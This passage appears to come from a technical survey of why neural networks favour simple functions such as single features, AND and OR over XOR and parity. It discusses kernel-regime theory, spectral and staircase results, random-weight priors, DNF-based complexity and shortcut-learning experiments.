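Lippl and Stachenfeld derived exact limits that hold without a large number of features. They call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For instance, a red circle must be as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. They measure similarity by multiplying the two activity patterns unit by unit and summing the products. A very wide layer of random units preserves this structure, because the similarity of two inputs after the layer depends only on their similarity before it.

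When a model learns only its readout, its score for a new pairing is a value for the colour plus a value for the shape, as in the opening section. This is because the output for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and a new pairing shares at most its colour or its shape with any of them. In general, the output is a sum of values, one for each of the input's components and combinations of components that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

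The theorem does not rule out XOR when inputs have more than two components. Suppose a model is trained on small objects with all four pairings of colour and animal, labelled by XOR, and on some large objects. The model has then seen every pairing, so the sum for a new large object can include the value of that object's pairing. The theorem limits how a model treats new pairings, but it allows the model to apply a learned XOR to familiar pairings in new contexts.

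The limit separates tasks that look alike.

| Task | Rule | Can a sum over familiar combinations solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic addition | Add the hidden values of two items | Yes |
| Context dependence | The context determines which of two features decides the answer | Yes, if each feature value has occurred in each context |
| Transitive ordering | If A > B and B > C, then A > C | Yes, with one rank per item |
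| Transitive equivalence | If A = B and B = C, then A = C | No |
| XOR of two hidden properties | Exactly one item has the property | No |

Transitive equivalence is XOR in another form when the items belong to two hidden classes, because two items are equivalent if both or neither belong to the first class. Context dependence also requires combining inputs. If c is +1 or −1 depending on the context, and f₁ and f₂ are the two features, the answer is (f₁ + f₂ + cf₁ − cf₂)/2, which includes the products cf₁ and cf₂. A kernel model (one that in effect learns only a readout over fixed features) can still extend the rule to new pairs of f₁ and f₂, because each product combines one feature with the context, and the model has seen those combinations in training.

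#### How strongly the layer encodes pairings

Which sum the model finds depends on what Lippl and Stachenfeld call salience, the share of a representation that encodes each component or combination. With two components, if each has salience s, their pairing has salience 1 − 2s. The layer encodes only single components at s = 0.5 and only pairings at s = 0. Assuming that objects with nothing in common have zero similarity, they calculated that the hidden cell's score is 2s²/(1 − 2s²) when the labels +1 and −1 follow a single component, as in the "pink" case above. The same calculation for three cells of XOR gives 2s(1 + s)/(1 − 2s²).

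| Salience of each feature | XOR data: score for the pink elephant (above 0 means OR) | "Pink" data: score for the pink elephant (above 0 means "pink") |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The preferred concept stays the same as long as the layer encodes single features at all. But as that encoding weakens, the preference for "pink" over "pink but not an elephant" fades much faster than the preference for OR over XOR, so a little noise could reverse the first preference. A single hidden layer of random rectified units lies near the second row. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) puts the share for pairings in such a layer at about 0.15, which makes s about 0.43. Stacking more random rectified layers pushes the salience of single components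 toward zero, and the model ends up as a lookup table that does not generalize.

Even on tasks that a sum can solve, the smallest norm causes two kinds of error. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one of them a memorization leak. In symbolic addition, the readout spreads its weights over everything that helps to fit the training data, including the pairings, and the share stored in pairings is missing for new pairs. If the training data contain every pair in which at least one item comes from a set of p items, and the hidden values average zero, the model multiplies the correct sum by

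m = ps/(1 + (p − 2)s)

With s = 0.4, the outputs for new pairs are 67% of the correct value when p = 1 and 89% when p = 4.

The other error is a shortcut bias. In their context task, each of the two features has six values, three for each category. The hardest version leaves out all nine pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Context alone then predicts the right answer for two thirds of the remaining data, but the wrong answer for all of the missing pairs. Models that encode context strongly, relative to pairings of context and feature, learn this shortcut, memorize its exceptions and score 0% on the missing pairs. Leaving out only four pairs lowers the shortcut's accuracy on the remaining data to 56%, and most of the representations they examined then generalize correctly.

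#### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on networks in which every layer was trained. They combined pictures of handwritten digits for convolutional networks, and small photographs for residual networks and Vision Transformers. Each picture category stood for one component, and they shuffled which category stood for which component in each of ten repetitions. The training sets had between 20,000 and 40,000 samples.

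A sum over familiar combinations closely predicted the networks' outputs on new ones. For the convolutional networks on the context task, it generally explained more than 95% of the variance. On symbolic addition, outputs for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the shortfall. On the context task, all three architectures scored above chance with one or four pairs missing from training and below chance with nine missing. A score below chance is strong evidence for the shortcut, since a network that had merely failed to learn the rule would score about 50%.

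These image tests used only tasks that sums can solve, so they do not show that trained networks cannot learn other tasks. The encoding in the convolutional networks also changed substantially during training, and the size of the errors did not match the theory's formula. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested readouts from 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to encode the position, shape and size of simple figures separately. None of the readouts systematically solved transitive equivalence.

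Cheng and Lippl extended the theory to rules with exceptions, such as a ranking in which one low item beats a higher one. The kernel model gives every item a rank and stores the exception as an extra value for that pair. Its predictions for new pairs depend only on the ranks, which the exception also distorts. When Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned pretrained language models on such rankings, the models generalized to new pairs and made the kind of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

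### The order in which networks learn

Gradient descent on a readout also fits strongly encoded components sooner. If a layer encodes the product of two features a tenth as strongly as the features, the product has a hundredth of their variance, and the readout takes about 100 times as many steps to learn it. Whole networks show a related pattern called spectral bias, in which they fit slow variations in a curve before rapid ones. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits groups led by Rahaman and by Xu with discovering this at about the same time. For functions of on-off features, degree plays a role similar to that of frequency.

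The usual explanation for the bias toward low frequencies is that they lie along the directions in which gradient descent makes the fastest progress, as *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes. Those directions depend on the data and the network. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) constructs inputs for which the network learns frequencies near a chosen value first, even before lower ones. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the strength of the bias also depends heavily on the type of unit, and rectified units weaken it.

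If the training data include all four cells of XOR, a readout that can represent XOR will eventually learn it, and the bias toward simple functions only delays this. If the data include no examples with both features (pink elephants), the minimum-norm readout ends with OR however long training continues. The separate effects of the two features together explain two thirds of the variance of AND but none of the variance of balanced XOR, so a network can make quick early progress on "pink elephant" by first learning "pink" and "elephant".

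### When the features themselves change

The theorems about random features and familiar combinations apply to the kernel regime, in which a network's internal features stay nearly fixed and training in effect adjusts only a linear readout. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights come close to this regime. In the feature-learning regime, which small initial weights encourage, the internal features change to suit the task. The main objection to drawing conclusions about neural networks from kernel theory is that useful networks learn features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that even deep convolutional networks cannot efficiently learn certain hierarchical functions in the kernel regime, although a network with the same architecture generated those functions.

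Lippl and Stachenfeld found that feature learning lets networks generalise on transitive equivalence. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 rectified units and varied only the scale of the initial weights. Networks in the kernel regime learned the training pairs but failed on new ones, as the theorem requires, while networks with tiny initial weights answered the new pairs correctly. Small initial weights lead to solutions with few distinct features, so the same unit came to respond to several equivalent items. Once a unit has the same weights for A, B and C, what it learns from A = B and B = C also applies to A = C.

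That mechanism needs other examples from which the network can learn that A and C belong together. A single hidden pink elephant comes with no such examples, and networks that learn features still tend toward the additive rule in that case. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, two-layer networks in a feature-learning regime gave the true product more weight than random features models did, but still showed the low-degree bias. Lippl and Stachenfeld's feature-learning networks also relied on the context shortcut when nine pairs were missing.

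#### Judging same and different

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a broader version of XOR. A network receives two symbols, each a random list of d numbers, and must decide whether they are the same. If each symbol were a single on-off feature, detecting a difference would be XOR. The network trains on pairs drawn from L symbols and is tested on symbols it has never seen. A setting called richness controls how much the hidden layer changes during training.

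The analysis starts with a hand-built solution that has four hidden units. Two units apply equal weights to the two symbols, and their activity counts toward the answer "same". The other two apply opposite weights, and their activity counts toward "different". When the symbols match, the opposite weights cancel and only the "same" units respond. When the symbols differ, both kinds of unit respond equally strongly on average, so the "different" units need to count for more. If they count ρ times as much, the network correctly classifies a share (2/π) arctan ρ of the differing pairs, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10.

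Training in the rich regime led to the same arrangement of weights. Tong and Pehlevan proved that this arrangement has the largest margin in a simplified network with units that square their input, fixed output weights and unlimited training symbols. For ordinary rectified units, they derived an approximate formula for accuracy on new symbols, which gives 91% after training on three symbols and 97% after five, regardless of d. For the kernel regime, they proved that the number of training symbols needed grows no faster than the square of d, and simulations agreed with this scaling. A preference for large margins therefore does not always work against XOR-like concepts, because when training can adjust the hidden weights as well as the readout, the network with the largest margin can be one that computes the relation directly.

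Richer networks also needed fewer examples when the inputs were images of random patterns or of shapes made from five squares, and they handled larger images better. When networks judged whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same category, richer networks again tended to do better, but the richest did worst, which Tong and Pehlevan suggest may be due to overfitting. In all of these tasks, the training data included both matching and differing pairs, which no sum of separate values for the two inputs can fit. The experiments therefore show that feature learning helps networks learn and extend an XOR-like relation, but they do not test whether a network would choose that relation over a simpler rule that fits equally well.

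#### Staircases

Feature learning has difficulties of its own with XOR. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three features hidden among d input features:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃

h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Any linear method over fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network that learns its features can learn h₂ from a number of examples proportional to d, but that many are not enough for h₁. With 100 input features, and ignoring constant factors, the network can learn h₂ from a hundred examples, while a linear method needs at least a million.

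The network can learn h₂ one feature at a time. The hidden units' weights on the relevant features start near zero. The term z₁ pushes the weight on the first feature away from zero. Once that weight has grown, the term z₁z₂ does the same for the weight on the second feature, and so on. In h₁, the three features matter only together, so the network cannot start by learning one of them. Abbe and colleagues proved that a function can be learned from a number of examples proportional to d only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. They also proved that this condition is sufficient except for a few special functions. Their work generalizes *The staircase property* (2021), which proved that certain deep networks with sparse connections learn a narrower class of such functions efficiently.

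AND meets the condition because it contains each feature on its own as well as their product. XOR fails because it contains only the product, which introduces two new features at once. XOR's disadvantage relative to AND arises while the network is learning its hidden weights, even though the network can easily represent XOR.

The staircase results assume balanced data, in which each feature is present half the time and independently of the others. If both features instead have an average of μ, writing each as its average plus a deviation u gives

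x₁x₂ = μ² + μu₁ + μu₂ + u₁u₂

XOR now includes terms that each depend on only one feature's deviation, and these are the first steps that training lacked before. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* uses this effect in a training schedule that starts with inputs in which few features are present and gradually adds the other inputs. A network trained on this schedule learned the parity of 30 bits, which the same network failed to learn with ordinary training on as many as 100,000 examples.

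## Networks with random weights and networks with an altered bias

A bias toward simple functions could come from gradient descent, or the network could have it before training starts. Researchers can separate the two by drawing all of a network's weights at random, without training it, and recording the label it gives every possible input. Seven yes-or-no features allow 128 inputs, so each draw produces a string of 128 zeros and ones that completely describes the Boolean function the network computes. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such strings.

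Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the correspondence between weights and functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions take up far more of the weight space than others. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and researchers estimate it by counting how often f appears in random samples. If training ends near a random point among the weight settings that fit the data, then of two functions that both fit, it is more likely to produce the one with the larger P(f).

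### What a random readout computes

The smallest case is a linear readout on its own. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a theorem about a readout without the constant b. Its features are coded as 0 or 1, and each weight is as likely to be positive as negative. If t is the number of inputs that the readout labels "yes", then t takes every value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 with the same probability:

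P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ

The proof works by drawing the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. The 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely, and for any given sizes, each pattern gives a different t. Suppose there are two weights, on "pink" and "elephant", and the one on "pink" is larger in size. If both weights are positive, three kinds of object pass. If only the pink weight is positive, two pass, and if only the elephant weight is positive, one passes. If both are negative, none pass.

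With seven features, the function that labels everything "no" has probability 1/128, while all the functions that label exactly 64 inputs "yes" have a combined probability of 1/128. A random readout therefore favours individual functions with lopsided labels, which the 2019 paper calls a bias toward low entropy. By that measure, AND and OR are simpler than "pink", because they split the four kinds of object three to one and "pink" splits them evenly. XOR also splits them evenly, so it has the same entropy as "pink".

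For two features, three-dimensional geometry gives the exact probability of every concept, even with the constant included. The table assumes that all weights and the constant come from the same normal distribution.

| Concept | Features 0/1, no constant | Features 0/1, constant | Features ±1, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing qualifies | 25% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| "pink" | 12.5% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
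| OR | 25% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| AND | 0% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| XOR | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, "pink" is about two and a half times as likely as AND, which fits the weak form of the hypothesis. In the first column, OR is twice as likely as "pink", which contradicts it. Whether a random readout favours single features therefore depends on the coding. XOR remains excluded when the coding changes, but this is because the readout cannot represent it, so the exclusion is not evidence about preference.

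The 2019 paper also proved that adding layers of rectified units strengthens the bias toward lopsided functions in very wide networks. These networks can compute XOR, so P(f) can measure a real bias in them.

### Why common functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 rectified units, drawing weights up to 10¹⁰ times. The frequencies fitted a simple rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common function turns up in about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and 10¹⁰ draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice.

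All the common functions had short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly one can describe an object:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound rests on a counting argument. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Anyone who knows the network's design can therefore identify such a function by its rank in order of probability, which takes about ten bits. Specifying the design adds little to this description, since it takes only a few lines of code.

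The argument shows that common functions are simple, but the bound would still hold if a simple function almost never appeared. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also doesn't prove that a network produces some functions more often than others, which they had to establish by sampling.

No program can compute the ideal measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, so they used the Lempel–Ziv method, which also underlies common file-compression software. It reads the string of labels from left to right and splits it into "words". Each word continues as long as it can be copied from earlier in the string, and ends with the first digit that breaks the copy. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For strings of only zeros or only ones, the complexity is just the logarithm.

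If the last two of seven features are "pink" and "elephant", XOR's labels are 0110 repeated 32 times. The method cuts this string into four words, 0, 1, 10 and the rest, because everything after the first four digits copies earlier digits. Reading the string backwards also gives four words. The string has 128 digits, and the base-2 logarithm of 128 is 7, so XOR has a complexity of 4 × 7 = 28.

### Changing the strength of the bias

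A correlation between simplicity and P(f) does not show whether the bias makes networks generalize. Earlier work could not settle this, because changing the distribution of the weights hardly affected the bias in networks of rectified units. Multiplying every weight in such a network by eight mostly just makes the output larger, so the labels stay the same apart from the effect of the constants.

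In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues got around this by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1. With large weights, most of these units have outputs near −1 or +1, and a small difference between two inputs can flip some of them from one to the other. Each further layer amplifies the difference, so similar inputs end up producing nearly unrelated activity. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

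The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of those inputs. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 and drew 10⁸ networks from each weight distribution. At a standard deviation of 1, the bias toward simple functions resembled that of networks with rectified units, and it weakened steadily as the standard deviation rose.

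They then trained the networks until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 training inputs, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple target functions, networks with a weight scale of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a scale of 8. Over 1,000 random starts, the networks with a scale of 1 typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those with a scale of 8 learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

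#### An exact balance

Even the network with a weight scale of 8 had a strong bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It still generalized badly, because complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. At a weight scale of 1, the measured distribution over K was nearly flat, so the training data can determine which level is favoured.

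If the probability falls only as 2^(−αK), with α below 1, the total probability at each complexity level grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. With α = 0.5, they are about 10¹⁵ times as likely. A learner with this prior almost always finds a complex function that happens to fit, even though each simple function is much more likely than each complex one.

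In 10,000 runs with 100 training inputs, the networks with a scale of 1 never learned a function with a complexity above about 70, and the networks with a scale of 8 never learned one below about 70.

Weakening a network's bias toward simple functions moves probability away from both "pink" and XOR ("pink or an elephant but not both") and toward functions that follow no pattern. XOR loses probability too because XOR of two features is very simple compared with most functions of seven features. Its complexity is 28, close to the 31.5 of one target on which the researchers compared the networks in detail. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes the limiting case, in which all functions become equally likely in infinitely deep chaotic tanh networks. XOR would then be as likely as "pink", and a network would almost never find either unless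 the data specified the correct output for nearly every input.

The experiment also weakens the case that the linear readout causes the bias, because the networks at both weight scales have a linear readout but their random layers pass it different codes. At a weight scale of 1, inputs that share most of their features produce similar activity, so the readout tends to give them the same label. In the chaotic regime, the code is closer to a local code, which generalizes little.

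#### How much data it takes to overrule the prior

Mingard and colleagues combined the prior with the data in a simple formula. After training on m examples, the average probability of ending with function f is approximately proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

where ε is the share of all inputs on which f gives the wrong label. The second factor is the chance that f survives m random examples without a mistake. When they grouped functions by complexity, this formula predicted the complexity of the functions that training found, for both strengths of bias and for several sizes of training set.

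The formula also shows how quickly training examples can overcome a preference for OR over XOR. When XOR is the target, OR is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, so it fits 16 random examples with a probability of 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, and 64 examples with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. If OR started out 100 times as likely as XOR, the two would be about equally likely after 16 examples. But if the training set leaves out pink elephants, the only inputs on which OR and XOR differ, no amount of data makes OR less likely relative to XOR.

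The formula relies on training behaving like random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by comparing how often training found particular functions with the probabilities from an approximation for infinitely wide networks. The two agreed well when they assumed a large spread for the random weights and much less well with a smaller one. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at each step, often failed to fit the Boolean training data, so they used a version that returns more often to examples the network gets wrong. The comparison therefore covers only networks that fit the data. It leaves out cases in which a network never learns XOR or parity, which the staircase results address.

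#### Images

Image datasets have too many possible labellings to list, so Mingard and colleagues replaced Lempel–Ziv complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. They used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Raising the weight scale or adding layers again made predictions on new images worse. On MNIST, random networks with a larger weight scale also produced more complex labellings. When the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage.

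These results suggest that the balance between simplicity and number matters beyond Boolean functions. We can learn little about XOR from them, because the critical sample ratio is the same for XOR and "pink". For Boolean functions, this ratio is the share of inputs whose label we can change by flipping one feature. Flipping the colour changes the label of every object under both "pink" and XOR, so both have a ratio of 100%. AND has a ratio of 75%, because changing one feature of a grey non-elephant never makes it a pink elephant.

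### What the referees disputed

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Communications*, one referee recommended rejection, objecting mainly that nobody uses ten-layer networks of width 40 on seven Boolean variables. The referee suggested that the paper's title name this setting instead of deep neural networks in general. The researchers replied that physicists learned much about magnetism from the Ising model, a grid of on-off spins that leaves out most properties of real magnets. They also pointed to their results for infinitely wide networks and added a test with 128 input features. In that test, a standard network generalized on simple functions, networks with slightly larger weights failed to generalize even on those, and none generalized on complex functions.

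The objection is a serious one for claims about photographs or language, but it matters less here because the hypothesis about XOR is itself about Boolean functions of a few features. The new test helps address a different concern, that the result depends on training on half of all possible inputs. With 128 features, any feasible training set covers a negligible share of them.

Another referee argued that the theory of infinitely wide networks had already largely explained why networks with too many weights still generalize. In that limit a network behaves like a kernel model, and the theory predicts its error from how well the target matches the functions that the kernel favours. The researchers replied that this predicts the size of the error but doesn't explain why the network and the task match. They argued that explaining the match requires considering all the functions the network could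 have learned but didn't. The referee accepted the revised paper.

The kernel theory is nonetheless more informative than the complexity argument about a choice between two particular concepts. It predicts that a readout over random features, trained on three of XOR's four cells, generalises to OR, and it gives the score. The complexity argument explains why networks favour simple functions over the vast number of patternless ones, but XOR and OR are both simple, and the bound allows either to be more common.

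The same referee asked about weight scales below 1. Additional experiments showed that the distribution over complexity stays roughly flat there and starts to deviate clearly at a scale of about 1.5 for ten layers. At very small scales, the opposite extreme from the chaotic regime, the tanh units operate in the nearly linear middle of their range, so the whole network approaches a linear one, which cannot compute XOR.

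### Compressible but not separable

Some functions, such as parity, have a short description but are not linearly separable. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post, gives the example of checking whether an image has an odd number of black pixels.

The table below compares six functions of seven features by the measures used in this work. K_DNF is the length of the shortest formula of a certain kind, explained below.

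| Function | Lempel–Ziv complexity | K_DNF | Average sensitivity | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "no" | 7 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| last feature | 21 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| fourth feature | 28 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| AND of the last two | 24.5 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| XOR of the last two | 28 | 4 | 2 | no |
| parity of all seven | 91 | 448 | 7 | no |

XOR of the last two features has the same Lempel–Ziv complexity as "the fourth feature is present". The fourth feature scores higher than the last one, although the two concepts differ only in how the features are numbered. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the measure depends on the order of the inputs and consider the effect negligible for simple orderings. That is reasonable when complexities range from 7 to about 160, as in their sample, but when comparing "pink" with XOR, the order of the features matters as much as the concept does. A measured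 bias toward low Lempel–Ziv complexity is therefore not evidence that networks prefer "pink" to XOR.

Parity of all seven features looks complex in the table because the strings are short. Each additional feature doubles the length of parity's string but adds only two words. With 20 features, parity's string has 39 words and a complexity of 780, while a typical function takes about a million bits to describe. If P(f) depended only on compressed length, random networks would compute parity vastly more often than a typical function.

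Valle Pérez and colleagues also compared P(f) with other measures, including one based on sensitivity and one based on the size of a Boolean formula, and found that all of them correlated with P(f) and with one another. Measures that correlate across a large sample can still rank a few functions very differently, as these do with parity. Experiments on transformers, covered in a later section, show a bias against sensitive functions.

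### Measuring formulas instead of strings

In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) studied a network in which the connection between weights and complexity is exact. Mingard's thesis gives the details. Every hidden weight is −1, 0 or +1, and the constants are set so that each hidden unit computes an AND of some features or their negations. The readout takes the OR of the hidden units and may negate the result. If the order of the hidden units is ignored, each setting of the weights corresponds to one formula in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs.

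K_DNF is the total number of times features appear in the shortest such formula. For "pink and elephant", it is 2. XOR needs two ANDs, "pink and not elephant" and "elephant and not pink", so its K_DNF is 4. Parity of n features needs a separate AND for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations in which an odd number of features are present, and each AND includes all n features, so its K_DNF is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. K_DNF is also the smallest number of nonzero hidden weights with which the network can compute the function.

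The measure thus ranks "pink" below AND and AND below XOR, as the hypothesis does. It differs from Lempel–Ziv complexity on parity, whose K_DNF grows exponentially with the number of features. A function of n features never needs a description much longer than its 2ⁿ labels, yet parity's K_DNF is n/2 times that number. Mingard regards this as a defect in a general measure of complexity and also considers a version that counts only the ANDs. This version gives AND a complexity of 1, XOR 2 and parity 2ⁿ⁻¹.

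#### How often random weights give XOR

With two features and two hidden units, this network has only 162 settings, few enough to count.

| Concept | Settings | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| "pink" | 18 | 11.1% |
| AND | 9 | 5.6% |
| XOR | 4 | 2.5% |
| nothing qualifies | 5 | 3.1% |

This network can compute all 16 concepts, but before any training it computes "pink" more often than AND, and AND more often than XOR. "Pink" is 4.5 times as common as XOR, a difference that a handful of examples would outweigh. Formula length doesn't fully explain these frequencies, since "nothing qualifies" has the shortest formula of all but is less common than "pink".

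With four features, parity requires eight different ANDs, and the network has eight hidden units, so each unit must compute a different one. The probability of this is 8!/3³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If all 65,536 functions of four features were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 700,000 times that of parity. Mingard's 10⁸ random draws produced all but 631 of the functions, and parity was among those missing.

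In larger networks, AND becomes more likely than "pink". With seven features and 64 hidden units, a single unit that responds to the wrong objects stops the network from computing the concept. For "pink", the third of all possible ANDs that include "pink" are harmless, while for XOR only two ninths are. For AND, the network can compute "not pink or not an elephant" and negate it, which makes five ninths harmless. These shares multiply over 64 units, so "pink" becomes more than 10¹¹ times as likely as XOR, and AND more than 10¹² times as likely as "pink". XOR is the least likely of the three in both the small and the large network, which supports the strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form holds in the small network but fails in the large one, where the prior favours functions that give nearly all objects the same label.

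These figures depend on the network's design. Mingard notes that the prior of this discrete network changes strongly with its width, unlike that of ordinary networks, and that very wide versions almost always compute a constant. The hidden units are also built to detect ANDs, which favours concepts that a few ANDs can express. If they computed XORs of features instead, a single unit could compute parity. The prior against XOR therefore comes from the kind of hidden unit, and the readout only combines the units' outputs.

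#### Adding a penalty on large weights

Weight decay, a common training technique, penalizes large weights. In the discrete network it acts as a penalty on long formulas, multiplying the probability of each function by approximately e^(−λK_DNF), where λ is the strength of the penalty. This shifts the bias toward functions with short formulas, the opposite direction from the chaotic networks.

Mingard trained discrete networks with seven input features on between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible inputs. The training procedure samples weight settings at random and favours those that fit. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four features but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. Weight decay made these smaller parities, of up to four features, easier to learn. For parity of four features, the network found the exact formula with eight ANDs.

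A stronger preference for short formulas thus helped the networks learn an XOR-like function. Parity of four features has a K_DNF of 32, which is long compared with the formula for "pink" but short compared with most formulas that fit the same data by listing examples one by one. Whether simplicity bias works for or against XOR therefore depends on which other functions fit the data. XOR is often the simplest function left when the data rule out "pink", AND and OR.

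Parity of all seven features has no such advantage, since no other function needs a longer formula. More training data made the predictions worse. A four-feature version of the hidden pink elephant example shows how this happens. If the network is trained on the first eight of the 16 inputs in numerical order, parity of the last three features fits them perfectly and has a shorter formula. But the first feature is absent from those eight inputs and present in the other eight, where it reverses every label, so a network that learns the shorter formula gets every unseen input wrong.

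Ordinary networks of rectified units, trained by gradient descent on the same functions, behaved similarly in most respects but learned the longer parities more easily. Mingard attributes the difference to a slightly weaker simplicity bias. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) provide other evidence that short formulas matter in ordinary training. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, they observed that gradient methods converge to compact solutions in which individual units match the ANDs of the target formula, although many other solutions fit the data perfectly. However, each feature appears only once in their formulas. This allows "pink elephant or striped tiger" but excludes XOR, whose shortest formula uses both features twice.

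## Experiments in which a simple and a complex feature compete

Random networks compute "pink" more often than XOR, but a trained network might use either when both fit its data. To find out which it uses, researchers train a network on data in which an easy feature and a hard one both predict the label, then test it on examples where the two features disagree. For example, suppose every "yes" object is pink and has stripes or spots but not both, while every "no" object is grey and has both patterns or neither. A network could reach perfect accuracy by learning either "pink" or the XOR of stripes and spots. If it is then shown a pink object with both patterns, it will answer "yes" if it learned "pink" and "no" if it learned the XOR.

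The training data here include all four combinations of the two patterns, so they fully specify the XOR, unlike the data in the hidden pink elephant example. Researchers can also remove the easy feature and retrain the network to see whether it could have learned the hard one.

The outcome depends on both how well each feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it from the input (its availability). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a way to generate data that varies the two independently. Its theory predicts that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one, and this also happened in its experiments. In images, changing the background's size, its colour or how fine its details were changed how readily networks used it as a shortcut, meaning a feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

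### When the less reliable feature wins

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on 256 examples, each with 32 bits of input. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that required computing an XOR. The hard feature agreed with the label on 90% of examples, and the researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%.

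When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the networks relied on the hard one, so they were able to learn it. But they switched to the easy feature before it was equally reliable, and already relied more on it when it agreed with the label 80% of the time. If the two features' errors are independent, the features then disagree on 26% of examples, and the hard feature is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. A network that follows the easy feature in these cases therefore loses accuracy even on data like its training data.

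Hermann and Lampinen could predict this preference from the untrained networks. They trained linear readouts, called linear probes, on a network's activity to find out what it encoded. Before the network was trained, the easy feature was easier to read. After training, probes could read it fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. Non-linear probes did little better, which suggests that the lower layers had mostly not computed the hard feature at all.

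Image networks gave similar results. When two of three features (an object's colour, shape and texture) each predicted the label perfectly, colour was easier to read from the trained networks than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. Probes of untrained networks gave the same order. Probing an untrained network thus measures a feature's availability independently of what the network later learns. Training sometimes made the less readable of the two predictive features harder to read than it had been before training.

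### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks did not use the complex features at all. These were "slabs", features whose values fall into separate bands that alternate between the two labels. XOR has this structure if one counts how many of its two features are present, because a count of 0 means "no", 1 means "yes" and 2 means "no". XOR therefore has three bands, and parity of four features has five. A slab is easier than parity in one respect, because the data already contain the count as a single direction, so the network doesn't have to learn which features to add.

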